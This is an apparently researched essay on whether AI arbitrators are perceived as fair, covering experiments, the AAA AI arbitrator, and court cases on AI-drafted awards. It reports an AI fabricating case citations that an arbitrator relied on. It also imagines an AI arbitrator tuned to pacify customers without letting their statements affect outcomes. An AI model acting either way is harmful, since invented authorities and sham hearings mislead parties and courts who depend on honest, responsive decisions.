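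Longer explanations aren't always better. In the university case, the general rule was much longer than in the other cases. When a human made the decision, people rated the empty reason higher than the general rule and about as high as the individualised reasons. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the extra detail overloaded readers, and they cite a 2016 study by René Kizilcec in which too much information reduced trust in an algorithm. A language model can easily write John a long explanation about a smudge, but he might find a short one fairer.

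### Respect, trust and the wish to appeal

The German participants judged somebody else's case. In a more recent study, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that they themselves had lost a case in a court that used AI. The researchers told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave some no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, gives the main results, all on seven-point scales.

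| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable (*cognitive trust*) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (*affective trust*) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These effects are large, but acceptance was low to begin with. Even with an explanation, participants' average intention to appeal was above the midpoint of the scale. Their reliance on the process rose only to about the midpoint, and their emotional confidence remained below it.

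Explaining how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining its recommendation. This is a little surprising because in the German study, reasons about the particular case were much more effective than general ones. But the two studies measured different things, and a description of how an AI works may be more informative than a general rule for allocating daycare places.

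All three groups in the press release received AI-assisted decisions. The results therefore show that explanations helped, but not that they narrowed a gap between AI and humans. Explanations might have increased trust just as much if a judge had decided without AI. The German experiment, which included human decisions with the same reasons, is much better evidence on this point.

The Dublin study suggests that explanations may increase trust partly by making people feel respected. Perceived respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says in the ResponseSource release that an explanation shows that the court respects people's need to understand a decision affecting them. This fits Lind and Tyler's theory that people look to procedures for signs of their standing in a group.

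Like other mediation analyses, this one can't establish that respect caused the trust. People who found the explanation convincing may have trusted the process more and therefore felt more respected. The percentages also don't conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that beliefs about voice and understanding explained only a small part of the human-AI gap. Respect could be the main reason an explanation helps without being the main reason people prefer a human.

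Who seems to be showing the respect also matters. In the Dublin study, a court was using AI, so participants could credit the court for taking the trouble to explain. John might not give similar credit to software that the shop's terms imposed on him. If respect has to come from an institution that people already value, the effect could be smaller for a private AI arbitrator than for a court.

The effect on appeals would matter most in court-ordered arbitration, where it could keep cases from going to trial. In binding arbitration like John's, an explanation might reduce his anger without changing what he does. However, the participants only imagined losing, and they could say they would appeal without having to pay a lawyer.

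### Letting people change the result

A more radical remedy is to give people some control over the outcome. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) with an algorithm that divided goods among group members. They explained the algorithm's standards of fairness, showed people how their stated preferences had led to the division, and then let the group adjust it together.

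Explaining the standards did not by itself make the algorithm seem fairer. Showing how it had reached the result raised some people's fairness ratings and lowered others'. Ratings rose consistently when the group could change the result. Participants could account for information the algorithm lacked, and when they tried to improve on its division, they learned how hard it was to please everyone.

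The mixed effect of explaining the result supports the idea that reasons can backfire. Somebody who sees how the algorithm used their preferences may notice that it missed something important. Readers in the German experiment had no private knowledge of the cases, so they couldn't tell if the authority had made a mistake. People in a dispute know a lot about their own case, so they may react more like Lee's participants than like those readers.

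Lee and colleagues called their procedure algorithmic mediation, which fits because the group could change what the algorithm proposed. The participants had what Thibaut and Walker call decision control, so an AI that let either side change the award in this way would no longer be an arbitrator.

A service could still borrow part of the idea by sending both sides a draft decision and giving them a week to agree on something else before the decision became binding. This might work well for two business partners dividing equipment, since each may want different things. It would probably help John less, because the shop has little reason to offer him anything once it knows it is about to win. He might benefit more from a chance to point out mistakes in the draft, which would give him a say but not control over the result.

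### Comparing the remedies

| Study | Design | Sample | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Vignette experiment with a human-only group | 1,598 Americans | A human checks every case, or only some | 0.56 or 0.20 points fairer than an algorithm alone |
| Lithuanian survey | Questionnaire about judges | 269 people, half with experience of court | Automate only some stages | People favoured more automation for gathering information than for later stages |
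| Henning and Langenbach | Vignette experiment with human-only groups | 4,250 Germans | Individualised reasons | Automated decisions 1.1 to 1.2 points fairer; gap fell from 0.58 to about 0.2 |
| Dublin study, in ResponseSource | Imagined loss in court, with AI assistance in every group | 859 UK adults | Explain the AI or its recommendation | Cognitive trust rose by 1.4 points; intention to appeal fell by 0.8 to 0.9 |
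| Lee and colleagues | Laboratory study of the same people before and after each change | Groups dividing goods | Let the group change the result | The division consistently seemed fairer |

Individualised reasons seem to have a larger effect than human involvement, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The German participants started with an unexplained decision, which left a lot of room for improvement. The Americans read a fairly full description of how the authority would assess each case, and rated even the algorithm alone above the middle of the scale. The German measure also included the fairness of the outcome, while the American one covered only the procedure.

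None of these experiments varied human checking and individualised reasons together, so they don't show whether the two effects add up or partly overlap. If people want a human mainly to make sure somebody has looked at their case, a reason that mentions its details could provide much of the same reassurance. But better reasons wouldn't be enough if people want a human to take responsibility for the decision.

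Courts could investigate this with the systems they already use, but only seven of the tools in the Nuffield Foundation's review of British justice had public evaluation data. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that the evaluations focused on efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks, and did not measure fairness or procedural legitimacy. Many claims about user satisfaction came from organisations that had not published their methods.

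The review, by Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University, also shows why individualised reasons can be hard to give in practice. She analysed more than 3,800 questions from over 1,000 users of a legal tool running on GPT-4, and 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. An arbitrator can't give John a reason specific to his case if he has only written "Can I get a refund for a damaged camera?" A form could require him to upload the photographs, and a conversational AI could ask when he first noticed the mark and whether it appears in every picture. The AI's questions would also let him put his case before the decision, which a letter of reasons sent afterwards can't do.

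## How have parties, arbitrators and courts responded to AI arbitration?

Arbitration lawyers mostly accept AI as an assistant but want a human to make the decision. In 2026 a Canadian court set aside an award after finding that the arbitrator had handed part of the job to AI. There is much less evidence of what the people and companies in dispute think. An AI arbitrator has been on sale in the United States since November 2025, but there seem to be no public figures on how many parties have used it or whether they thought it was fair.

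### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, first offered its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AI arbitrator now takes commercial disputes of the same kind. The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

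The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describe the following steps:

1. The claimant files online, agrees to the AI process and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the claimant and, where the contract already requires its arbitration, moves the case to its ordinary process.
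2. Each side sends written arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and each side checks the summaries of its own material.
3. The AI summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues. The parties comment on this for the human arbitrator.
4. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues, which the human arbitrator reviews and edits. It then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
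5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

John would get little from this service even if it took consumer cases, because he would have to pay $2,500 to claim $2,500. The service also requires both sides to accept the AI process, so its users are less likely than John to resent it from the start.

The parties can see whether the AI has understood their case before anyone decides it, which might reassure people who expect a machine to overlook things. But they get no hearing, and they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the reasoning contains a mistake, they find out only when the award is final, and the arbitrator may then correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

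The AI, rather than the parties, picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster, though a party can have that person removed by objecting on grounds such as bias.

### Who makes the decision?

The American Arbitration Association describes the AI's role differently in its rules and on its website. Under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews and finalises. On its website, the association says the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". Both statements can be true, but each would give a customer a rather different idea of the service.

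The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at launch, described the human arbitrator as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed". This makes it clearer that the arbitrator can disagree with the AI, but it doesn't show how often arbitrators do.

The association has good reason to emphasise both the human arbitrator and the AI. Parties pay for an award that courts will enforce, and experiments suggest that people find a decision fairer when a human has checked it. The savings, however, come from the AI. These two selling points conflict, because an arbitrator who reworks everything the AI produces removes most of the savings.

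The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments, which may be enough time for a small case decided on documents alone. But a losing party who suspected the arbitrator of signing the draft without reading it would struggle to prove it, because they would never have seen the draft. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses in any court case about the arbitration.

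The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* distinguishes the AI arbitrator from the association's *Resolution Simulator*, which gives one party a simulated, non-binding decision to help it prepare. The law firm Dechert wrote in April 2026 that the simulator would use the same AI reasoning as the arbitrator. If so, a party could try out several versions of its argument and submit whichever did best. Lawyers already rehearse in front of mock arbitrators, but the simulator would let them rehearse with nearly the same system that will draft the award.

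### Speed, cost and uptake

The American Arbitration Association advertises that cases with its AI arbitrator finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, citing "early results". But its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, citing "early testing", so they can't originally have come from paying customers' cases.

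The association had also projected an award in 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm briefing. That would be 40–50% faster, about twice the advertised improvement. The deadlines in the rules suggest this would be hard to achieve. If both sides use all their time, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time the parties have to comment on the AI's summaries, so they would have to file early to finish within 45 days of the claim.

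There is almost no public information about how often AI arbitrators are used. In early December 2026, the American Arbitration Association's product page listed five prizes and a nomination for its AI arbitrator, and 17 human arbitrators who work with it, but not the number of cases. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) mentioned in March that the system had handled its first official case, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a trade article written with AI assistance.

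### What lawyers and arbitrators think

In September 2026 the American Arbitration Association and Jus Mundi, a legal research company, published a survey of people who work in arbitration. The association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that respondents who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't, although concerns remained.

The title suggests that using AI makes people trust it, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, which could produce the same result without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 lawyers trust AI, and that 40 of them become regular users, compared with 10 of the 50 who distrust it. A survey would then find that 80% of regular users trust AI, compared with 20% of the others. To show that experience builds trust, researchers would need to give AI tools to a random half of a group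 of lawyers, or at least question the same lawyers before and after they started using them.

Both organisations also sell AI products to the legal profession, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that trust grows with use. A lawyer who trusts AI to find relevant cases may still not want it to decide a dispute.

In a 2025 survey independent of the association, the law firm White & Case asked people in international arbitration about using AI for particular tasks. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2026), by the lawyers Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma, reports that 77% were comfortable with AI helping to calculate damages, costs and interest, and 66% supported using it to summarise the parties' submissions.

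Singh and Sharma explain the first figure by saying that the task is arithmetic. That is true of interest on an agreed sum, but in many disputes the parties disagree mainly about how much a loss was worth, so the calculation depends on whose assumptions the arbitrator accepts. Summarising can also influence a decision. If a summary of John's evidence left out that the mark is in the same place in every photograph, a busy arbitrator might never notice this.

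Lawyers on a panel for younger practitioners at the Singapore International Arbitration Centre in August 2026 took a similar position, as Saluja and Chatterjee (2026) report in *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms*. Oliver Armas, who heads international arbitration at the law firm Hogan Lovells, thought tribunals could use AI for "everything except literally the decision-making", because deciding is "what we're paid for as arbitrators". He may well be right, though arbitrators have a financial interest in keeping that work.

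The panel disagreed more about disclosure. Michele Sonen of Jus Mundi thought that tribunals should disclose their use of AI but was wary of institutions making this compulsory. Alexander Fenner, a lawyer at Boeing, saw little benefit in a tribunal using AI without informing the parties. Boeing is the kind of company that pays for arbitration and is bound by the award, so Fenner's view is the closest of these to a disputant's, although he is only one lawyer at a very large company.

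### The award that cited cases that don't exist

Osman, a company that runs a care home in Montreal, claimed about C$1.2 million from the local health authority for places it had kept available before the first resident arrived. Its contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but Osman gave notice almost three years after the authority's final refusal to pay. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, therefore dismissed the claim in August 2025.

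Osman and its trade association asked a court to set the award aside. They argued that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy and that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision-making to generative AI. The health authority replied that using AI is not a ground for setting aside an award under Quebec law.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court agreed with the authority on this point but set the award aside. Justice Martin Sheehan relied on the existing ground that the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties agreed to. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten arbitrators and were entitled to expect that he would decide the case himself.

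The evidence that the arbitrator had used AI came from his footnotes, which cited an article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award to support his legal conclusions. Nobody could find the article, and the judgments and award did not exist. The reference numbers for the judgments led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator cited no other authorities for his own reasoning, as the other cases in his own award appeared only in his summary of the parties' arguments. No expert testified that the arbitrator had used AI, but the judge thought it more likely than not that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

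The judge's reasoning also applies to an arbitrator who reaches a decision himself and then asks AI for cases to support it, because the judge treated writing the reasons as part of deciding. He quoted Quebec's Court of Appeal, which said that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. If so, an arbitrator who reads a fluent draft instead of writing the reasons himself loses one of the best chances to change his mind.

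This is also the most serious objection to the American service, in which AI writes the first draft of every award. The association can reply that its arbitrators edit the key issues and comment on the AI's analysis before it drafts the award. Its customers have also agreed to this procedure, so it would be difficult to challenge an award on the ground that succeeded in Montreal. A losing party might do better to argue that the human arbitrator never carried out the promised review, though the limits on evidence would make this hard to prove.

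Like research on procedural justice, the judgment separates procedure from outcome. Quebec courts can't set aside an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, even if the award is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". Justice Sheehan rejected the public policy argument, noting that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement, so the arbitrator's conclusion may have been correct. But the judge thought that checking the sources properly might have led the arbitrator to reconsider, and ordered the parties to choose a new one.

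Osman's side had also argued at first that the arbitrator violated its right to be heard, but dropped this argument at the court hearing. The arbitrator had listened to both sides for half a day. The complaint that succeeded was about who had decided the case, so being heard was not enough to make the decision acceptable, at least to a party that had just lost a claim of this size.

The judge limited the ruling to serious cases. An award could stand if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a less important issue, and a wrong citation would not always be enough to set it aside. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* suggests this was the first time a state court set aside an AI-drafted award.

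The case was unusually easy to prove because the AI had invented its sources. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious mistakes. A more reliable system could write the whole award without leaving any evidence, so courts following this approach may mostly catch arbitrators who delegate carelessly.

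Justice Sheehan also warned that public confidence could suffer if people believed that a "disembodied or opaque machine" had made a decision. The experiments on perceived fairness give some support to this prediction, but nobody in the case asked the public or the parties how fair they thought the procedure was.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

The main American challenge began earlier and ended without resolving the issue. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game shop Steam, took its owner, Valve, to arbitration over alleged anticompetitive practices and lost. The American Arbitration Association administered the case before its AI service existed, and the arbitrator was human. In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal court to throw out the award, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI and had combined the case with others without LaPaglia's consent.

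LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. He alleged that the award contained false information that nobody had presented at the hearing. The arbitrator had mentioned using AI to write articles, and had said he wanted to decide quickly because of an upcoming trip to the Galápagos Islands. He issued the 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the last written arguments, in a case with a 2,000-page transcript. Reynolds notes in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that Valve denied the allegations.

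The speed is weak evidence that AI wrote the award, since 29 pages in 15 days is about two pages a day. LaPaglia also relied on ChatGPT's opinion that AI had probably written it, which is partly why The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) called the claim "iffy". The facts that the award allegedly invented are better evidence, but people also misremember long hearings. The evidence in Montreal was stronger because anyone could look up the citations and see that they were false.

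In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in December without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it would have mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains that the court lacked jurisdiction because the petition raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute fell short of the $75,000 needed to bring a case between citizens of different states. The court also could not base its jurisdiction on the subject of the original arbitration, because a Supreme Court precedent stops judges from looking through a petition to the dispute behind it, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026).

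Valve's win therefore doesn't mean the court approved of AI-written awards, but it does show a practical problem for consumers, whose claims are rarely worth $75,000. If John suspected that AI had secretly written the decision about his camera, a federal court would probably turn him away for the same reason.

In both cases, the losing party complained that a human they had expected to decide the dispute had secretly let AI do it. Part of the objection may have been to the secrecy, and neither case involved software that openly decided a dispute by itself.

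### What the rules say about delegating a decision

Professional bodies generally agree that a human should remain in charge, but have been vague about what that requires. Singh and Sharma reviewed guidance from the American Arbitration Association, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, and concluded that all three define only in general terms where AI assistance ends and deciding begins. *From Algorithms To Awards* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Blakes, also found significant gaps.

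Arbitration institutions also differ in how much they use AI. The American Arbitration Association lets AI draft the award. Its competitor JAMS offers AI transcription of hearings, according to Bloomberg Government.

Rules for judges are often blunter. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate their decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program, however capable. Justice Sheehan quoted the Council and applied the same principle to arbitrators, but accepted that they may use research assistants, clerks and translators as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons.

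On 3 June 2026, India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts. With 57 provisions, they are the most detailed attempt at rules so far. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and only the human decision-maker is accountable for the result. A month later, the court condemned two company law tribunals for relying on material that AI had invented, and confirmed that AI may be used only "in aid of adjudication".

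The regulations are a draft and cover courts, not arbitration. Singh and Sharma argue that arbitration shouldn't copy them wholesale, because lawyers, arbitrators and institutions use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. They would let a tribunal use AI to draft a timetable or a chronology of undisputed facts, which the tribunal could then adopt as its own. They also warn that confidentiality makes misuse harder to discover in arbitration. Anyone can find invented cases in a court judgment, but an award may be seen by only a few people, who have already paid their lawyers and want to move on.

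Requiring a human to be accountable doesn't determine how much of the work that human must do. The American service fits the general principle that a human makes the final decision, but it would be hard to reconcile with Justice Sheehan's view that the chosen arbitrator should write the reasons, unless the parties' agreement permits otherwise. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether it can.

### What disputants think

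Osman and LaPaglia objected to AI only after losing, when an objection could help overturn the result. Their opponents had won and defended the awards. This is consistent with the experiments in which people judged a procedure more favourably after getting what they wanted, but legal arguments are poor evidence of sincere opinions. Osman might not have objected to the same invented citations if they had supported its claim for C$1.2 million.

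Parties who use the association's service would provide better evidence. Each time a claimant proposes the AI arbitrator, the respondent must accept or refuse it with real money at stake, much like the choice that laboratory studies try to imitate. The refusal rate would need careful interpretation, since a respondent who expects to lose may refuse just to delay the case. But there appears to be no public data on refusals or on how many losers paid voluntarily, and no published interviews with winners and losers like those that researchers conducted with American litigants in the 1980s.

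## Is perceived fairness a good reason to keep human arbitrators?

On its own, perceived fairness is a weak reason to keep human arbitrators, because people can be content with a biased procedure and resent a sound one. A company can also learn how to keep the losing parties content. The better arguments for human arbitrators concern what an arbitrator owes the parties, regardless of how they feel afterwards. But most of these are arguments for a good procedure, which some human arbitrators fail to provide and some software might.

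The legal scholars who made these arguments were mostly writing about courts, which exercise state power. Arbitration depends on the parties' agreement, so some of the answers are different.

### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

John's feeling that he was treated fairly doesn't show that he was, because that depends on facts such as whether the arbitrator looked at his photographs or had a reason to favour the shop. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, describe research on public support for the courts as dealing with perceptions, not objective reality. MacCoun points out that Tyler has also written that his theory doesn't address whether people ought to obey legal authorities.

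A survey of perceived fairness can't show by itself that arbitrators should be human. Suppose people rated young arbitrators half a point less fair than older ones with the same record. Few of us would conclude that arbitration services should stop appointing young people. The comparison isn't perfect, because a ban would wrong the young arbitrators, while software has no career to lose. But it shows that the argument from fairness ratings to human arbitrators needs a moral premise about why the ratings matter.

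An argument for human arbitrators based on perceived fairness might assume that it is good for people to accept decisions willingly. *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice* (Tyler and Meares, 2014) reports that perceived procedural justice shapes the US Supreme Court's popular legitimacy more strongly than anything else, and litigants who thought their arbitration hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award. It is plausible, but not firmly established, that perceived fairness causes acceptance. Whether acceptance is good depends on the decision. If the arbitrator wrongly refused John's refund, it might be better for everyone except the shop if he complained.

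Satisfaction may also be valuable in itself. Chen and colleagues write that giving disputants "satisfaction and closure" is an essential part of any justice system. Someone who feels that an arbitrator heard them out may find it easier to stop thinking about the dispute.

Ratings can also be evidence of how fair a procedure was. A litigant who attended a hearing may have noticed that the arbitrator misread the contract or interrupted only one side. Readers of the camera story had no such opportunity, so the gap in their ratings reflects only what they expect of algorithms.

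### How much is satisfaction worth?

Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, shows why satisfaction can't decide the matter alone. If we judged procedures purely by their consequences, he writes, the value of each one would be:

U = S + A + B − C

Here S is the satisfaction people get from taking part, A is the benefit of accurate decisions, B is any other benefits and C is the other costs.

To take invented numbers, suppose that in a dispute like John's, the parties' satisfaction is worth $100 with a human arbitrator and $60 with an AI. Both are equally accurate, which is worth $400, and there are no other benefits. The human costs $300 and the AI costs $50. The human is then worth 100 + 400 − 300 = $200, and the AI 60 + 400 − 50 = $410. The extra $40 of satisfaction with the human doesn't justify the extra $250 in cost, but it would if the human cost only $20 more than the AI.

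Satisfaction alone could justify keeping human arbitrators only if it were the only thing that mattered. Solum sees no basis for this, partly because decisions affect people who aren't in the dispute. For example, a shop that expects accurate rulings has a reason to treat its other customers properly. He adds that some litigants may prefer a procedure that lets them take part even if it reaches the wrong result, but their preference can't justify denying other litigants what they are owed.

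Solum thinks satisfaction matters and may produce the kind of legitimacy that leads people to comply and keeps society stable. But he doesn't think it can create a moral obligation to respect a decision that someone has good reason to believe is wrong, as John does because he can see the smudge. Solum calls explaining that obligation the hard question of procedural justice.

### Fairness for show

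The most serious objection to relying on perceived fairness is that people in power can manufacture it. MacCoun gives an example from a study of injury cases. A judge and the lawyers had agreed on a settlement with no clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story. She then accepted the settlement.

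The judge did her a kindness if she most wanted to tell her story, but he misled her if she believed that her testimony could change the settlement. In MacCoun's other, less ambiguous example, an insurance executive asked him and a colleague how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

MacCoun compares this to the way con artists get their victims to accept the loss and go home quietly, which the sociologist Erving Goffman described in a 1952 essay. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did something similar.

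Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students thought a procedure was fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to affect the decision. The researchers warned that people would be even more likely to think so when a decision-maker hides that their opinions make no difference.

AI could make this kind of pacification much cheaper. A company could have its AI arbitrator hear out every customer, test thousands of closing messages and keep whichever led to the fewest complaints. Experiments have found that giving an empty reason can raise fairness ratings and that explanations can reduce people's intention to appeal. Neither effect depended on the decision being correct.

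Human arbitrators can pacify people too, so the worry about pacifying people is mainly an objection to using fairness ratings as the goal. It is also a problem for anyone who defends human arbitrators only because people rate them as fairer than AI. If a company closed that gap by making its AI more charming, they would have no argument left, even if the AI ignored everything customers told it.

MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it actually determines outcomes. This may be easier with software than with people, because a human arbitrator can't forget a customer's statement and decide the case again. An auditor could take hundreds of cases in which the statement contained something that should matter, and have the software decide them again without it. If the decisions never changed, the hearings gave customers no real influence.

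### What does an arbitrator owe the parties?

Some arguments for keeping human arbitrators don't depend on how people feel. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) defined adjudication as a process in which an institution guarantees people the chance to take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. He expressly included arbitration. A livestock show doesn't qualify, even if its judge is expert and impartial, because the judge has no duty to hear the farmers' arguments. Fuller also argued that because the parties take part by giving reasons, the proceeding is a farce unless the decision itself stands up to reason.

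Fuller's test is about participation as well as getting a good answer. He describes a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. Which museum gets the Renoir affects which should get the Cézanne, and the other paintings are linked in the same way. The museums would therefore have no clear issue to argue about, and a judge would be tempted to mediate instead. A computer might find an excellent division, but on Fuller's account the task still wouldn't be adjudication.

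Software that only detected smudges would be like the livestock judge. It might be right about John's lens, but he couldn't argue with it. An AI that read and answered his explanation of why the mark seems to move would come much closer to what Fuller had in mind.

Fuller's moral premise is that people bound by a decision should be able to influence it by reasoning. Whether software can respond to reasons is largely an empirical question. Chen and colleagues point out that if it can't, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms. As evidence that machines have a poor grasp of language, they cite a 2017 test in which adding ungrammatical distractions to a text cut some programs' accuracy in answering questions about it from over 75% to 7%. The result is out of date because those programs were far weaker than today's language models, but the kind of test was sensible. An arbitrator who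 responds to reasons should change the decision when a relevant argument changes and ignore irrelevant ones. Someone might still insist that the arbitrator must also understand the reasons, which no test of behaviour could establish.

Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, states the moral premise in terms of dignity. He argues that applying a rule to a person is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has a point of view on how the rule applies to them. A hearing respects people as "beings capable of explaining themselves". This is a claim about how people deserve to be treated, so it would still hold if surveys found that nobody minded being denied a hearing.

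It is less clear that Waldron's argument requires a human arbitrator. If respect has to come from the decision-maker's own attitude, a machine without attitudes can't provide it. But Waldron mostly describes what an institution does: it lets both sides present evidence, ensures that someone neutral attends to it, and gives reasons that respond to their arguments. An institution could do all of this with an AI arbitrator. The disagreement is then about what respect consists of, which better AI performance wouldn't resolve.

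Waldron also lists ten safeguards, including a legally trained judge, the right to a lawyer and some right of appeal. Ordinary human arbitration often lacks several of these. He requires them only when a government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss, so the list isn't a reason to reject private arbitration. But anyone who used it to reject AI arbitrators would have to reject many human ones too.

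Solum answers his own hard question similarly, arguing that a binding procedure is legitimate only if it gives people a right to take part, which includes observing, presenting evidence and arguments, and learning the reasons for the decision. John could then still think the result was wrong, but he couldn't complain that the arbitrator had never considered his side.

Solum tests this with a thought experiment about a secret criminal court that is always right. The defendant can't attend or submit anything. Solum thinks a defendant who knows that he is guilty and that the court has made no mistake still has a legitimate complaint. Letting him submit a video would help, but the procedure would still be unfair if he didn't know what else the court was considering. Solum concedes that some readers may not share these intuitions.

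If Solum is right, accuracy isn't enough for an AI arbitrator. An AI or human arbitrator who accepted John's photographs but never showed him the shop's reply would be in the same position as the court that accepts a video. Solum's argument rules out closed procedures, including the many that humans decide.

### Judging arbitrators by their results

Other scholars think the quality of decisions should matter more to us than who makes them. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, imagined a computer that scored a new case by comparing its facts with those of past cases. A positive score meant the plaintiff won, and a negative score meant the defendant won. A higher court could review close cases, which were those with scores between −0.05 and 0.05.

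D'Amato asked what we would lose by giving up human judgment, and suggested that some of it may just be bias. A judge might unconsciously favour people with a deferential manner, for example, but a computer wouldn't do this unless someone programmed it to. His argument assumed that the law could be made completely determinable, so that every case had an answer. Chen and colleagues reply that this hasn't happened and probably won't, and that algorithms trained on human decisions can learn human biases.

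D'Amato's point about cost is stronger, and it applies better to arbitration than to the courts he was writing about. He was replying to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who wrote an early program that imitated a psychotherapist and was appalled when psychiatrists took it seriously. Weizenbaum thought that tasks requiring wisdom should be left to humans. D'Amato answered that most people couldn't afford a human therapist, so their choice was between a computer and nothing. He didn't think the same was true of courts, because litigants don't pay the judge. But parties to arbitration usually do pay the arbitrator. If a human arbitrator would cost John more than the camera, insisting on one may leave him with no remedy. This argument depends on the moral premise that an imperfect hearing is better than none, and on the empirical premise that a human is unaffordable, which is false if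 the shop can pay.

D'Amato's proposal still wouldn't have covered John's case, because it left the facts to humans and D'Amato thought that small claims mostly depend on disputed facts. He would have started with procedural questions such as which state's law applies, where he thought endless argument mainly wasted money. Waldron acknowledges that letting people argue about the law makes it less predictable, but thinks that treating them as capable of reasoning requires accepting this. The two disagree about the value of argument, and measuring a computer's accuracy couldn't show which of them is right.

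In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh proposes judging an AI by its results and comparing it with average humans, not perfect ones. His argument doesn't require the law to be determinable. In his test, a computer and perhaps ten average practitioners perform the same tasks, and a panel of experts evaluates the work without knowing who did it. The panel judges legal opinions by whether it finds them persuasive. If the AI does at least as well as the average human, Volokh thinks it is good enough to replace one. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him as saying that it becomes "hard to say why we should prefer judges" whose work has proved worse.

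Whether an AI can pass Volokh's test is an empirical question. The test also rests on a moral premise, that only the quality of the work matters, which Solum's secret court is designed to refute. The two views differ less in practice, since Volokh says AI judges would have to explain their decisions to be credible. An AI that heard both sides, answered their arguments and passed the test could satisfy both scholars.

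However, a persuasive opinion can be wrong, and a very persuasive system might win over the panel with a bad argument. Volokh proposes a different test for findings of fact, which John's case would require. For instance, testers could smudge some lenses, clean others and see how often each arbitrator got the answer right.

An AI can also be as accurate as a human arbitrator but less fair. Suppose each decides 1,000 consumer cases and gets 100 wrong. Half of the human's mistakes go against customers and half against shops, while 90 of the AI's go against customers. Customers would then have good reason to object to the AI.

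In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considered several justifications for a legal right to a human decision-maker, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. He concluded that none of them supports a general right, and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. His proposal depends on the empirical premise that good design and testing can deal with bias and error, and on the moral premise that people have no further claim to a human once that is done. Huq was writing about decisions by the state. In arbitration, people may also be able to give up a human decision-maker by agreement.

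### What did John agree to?

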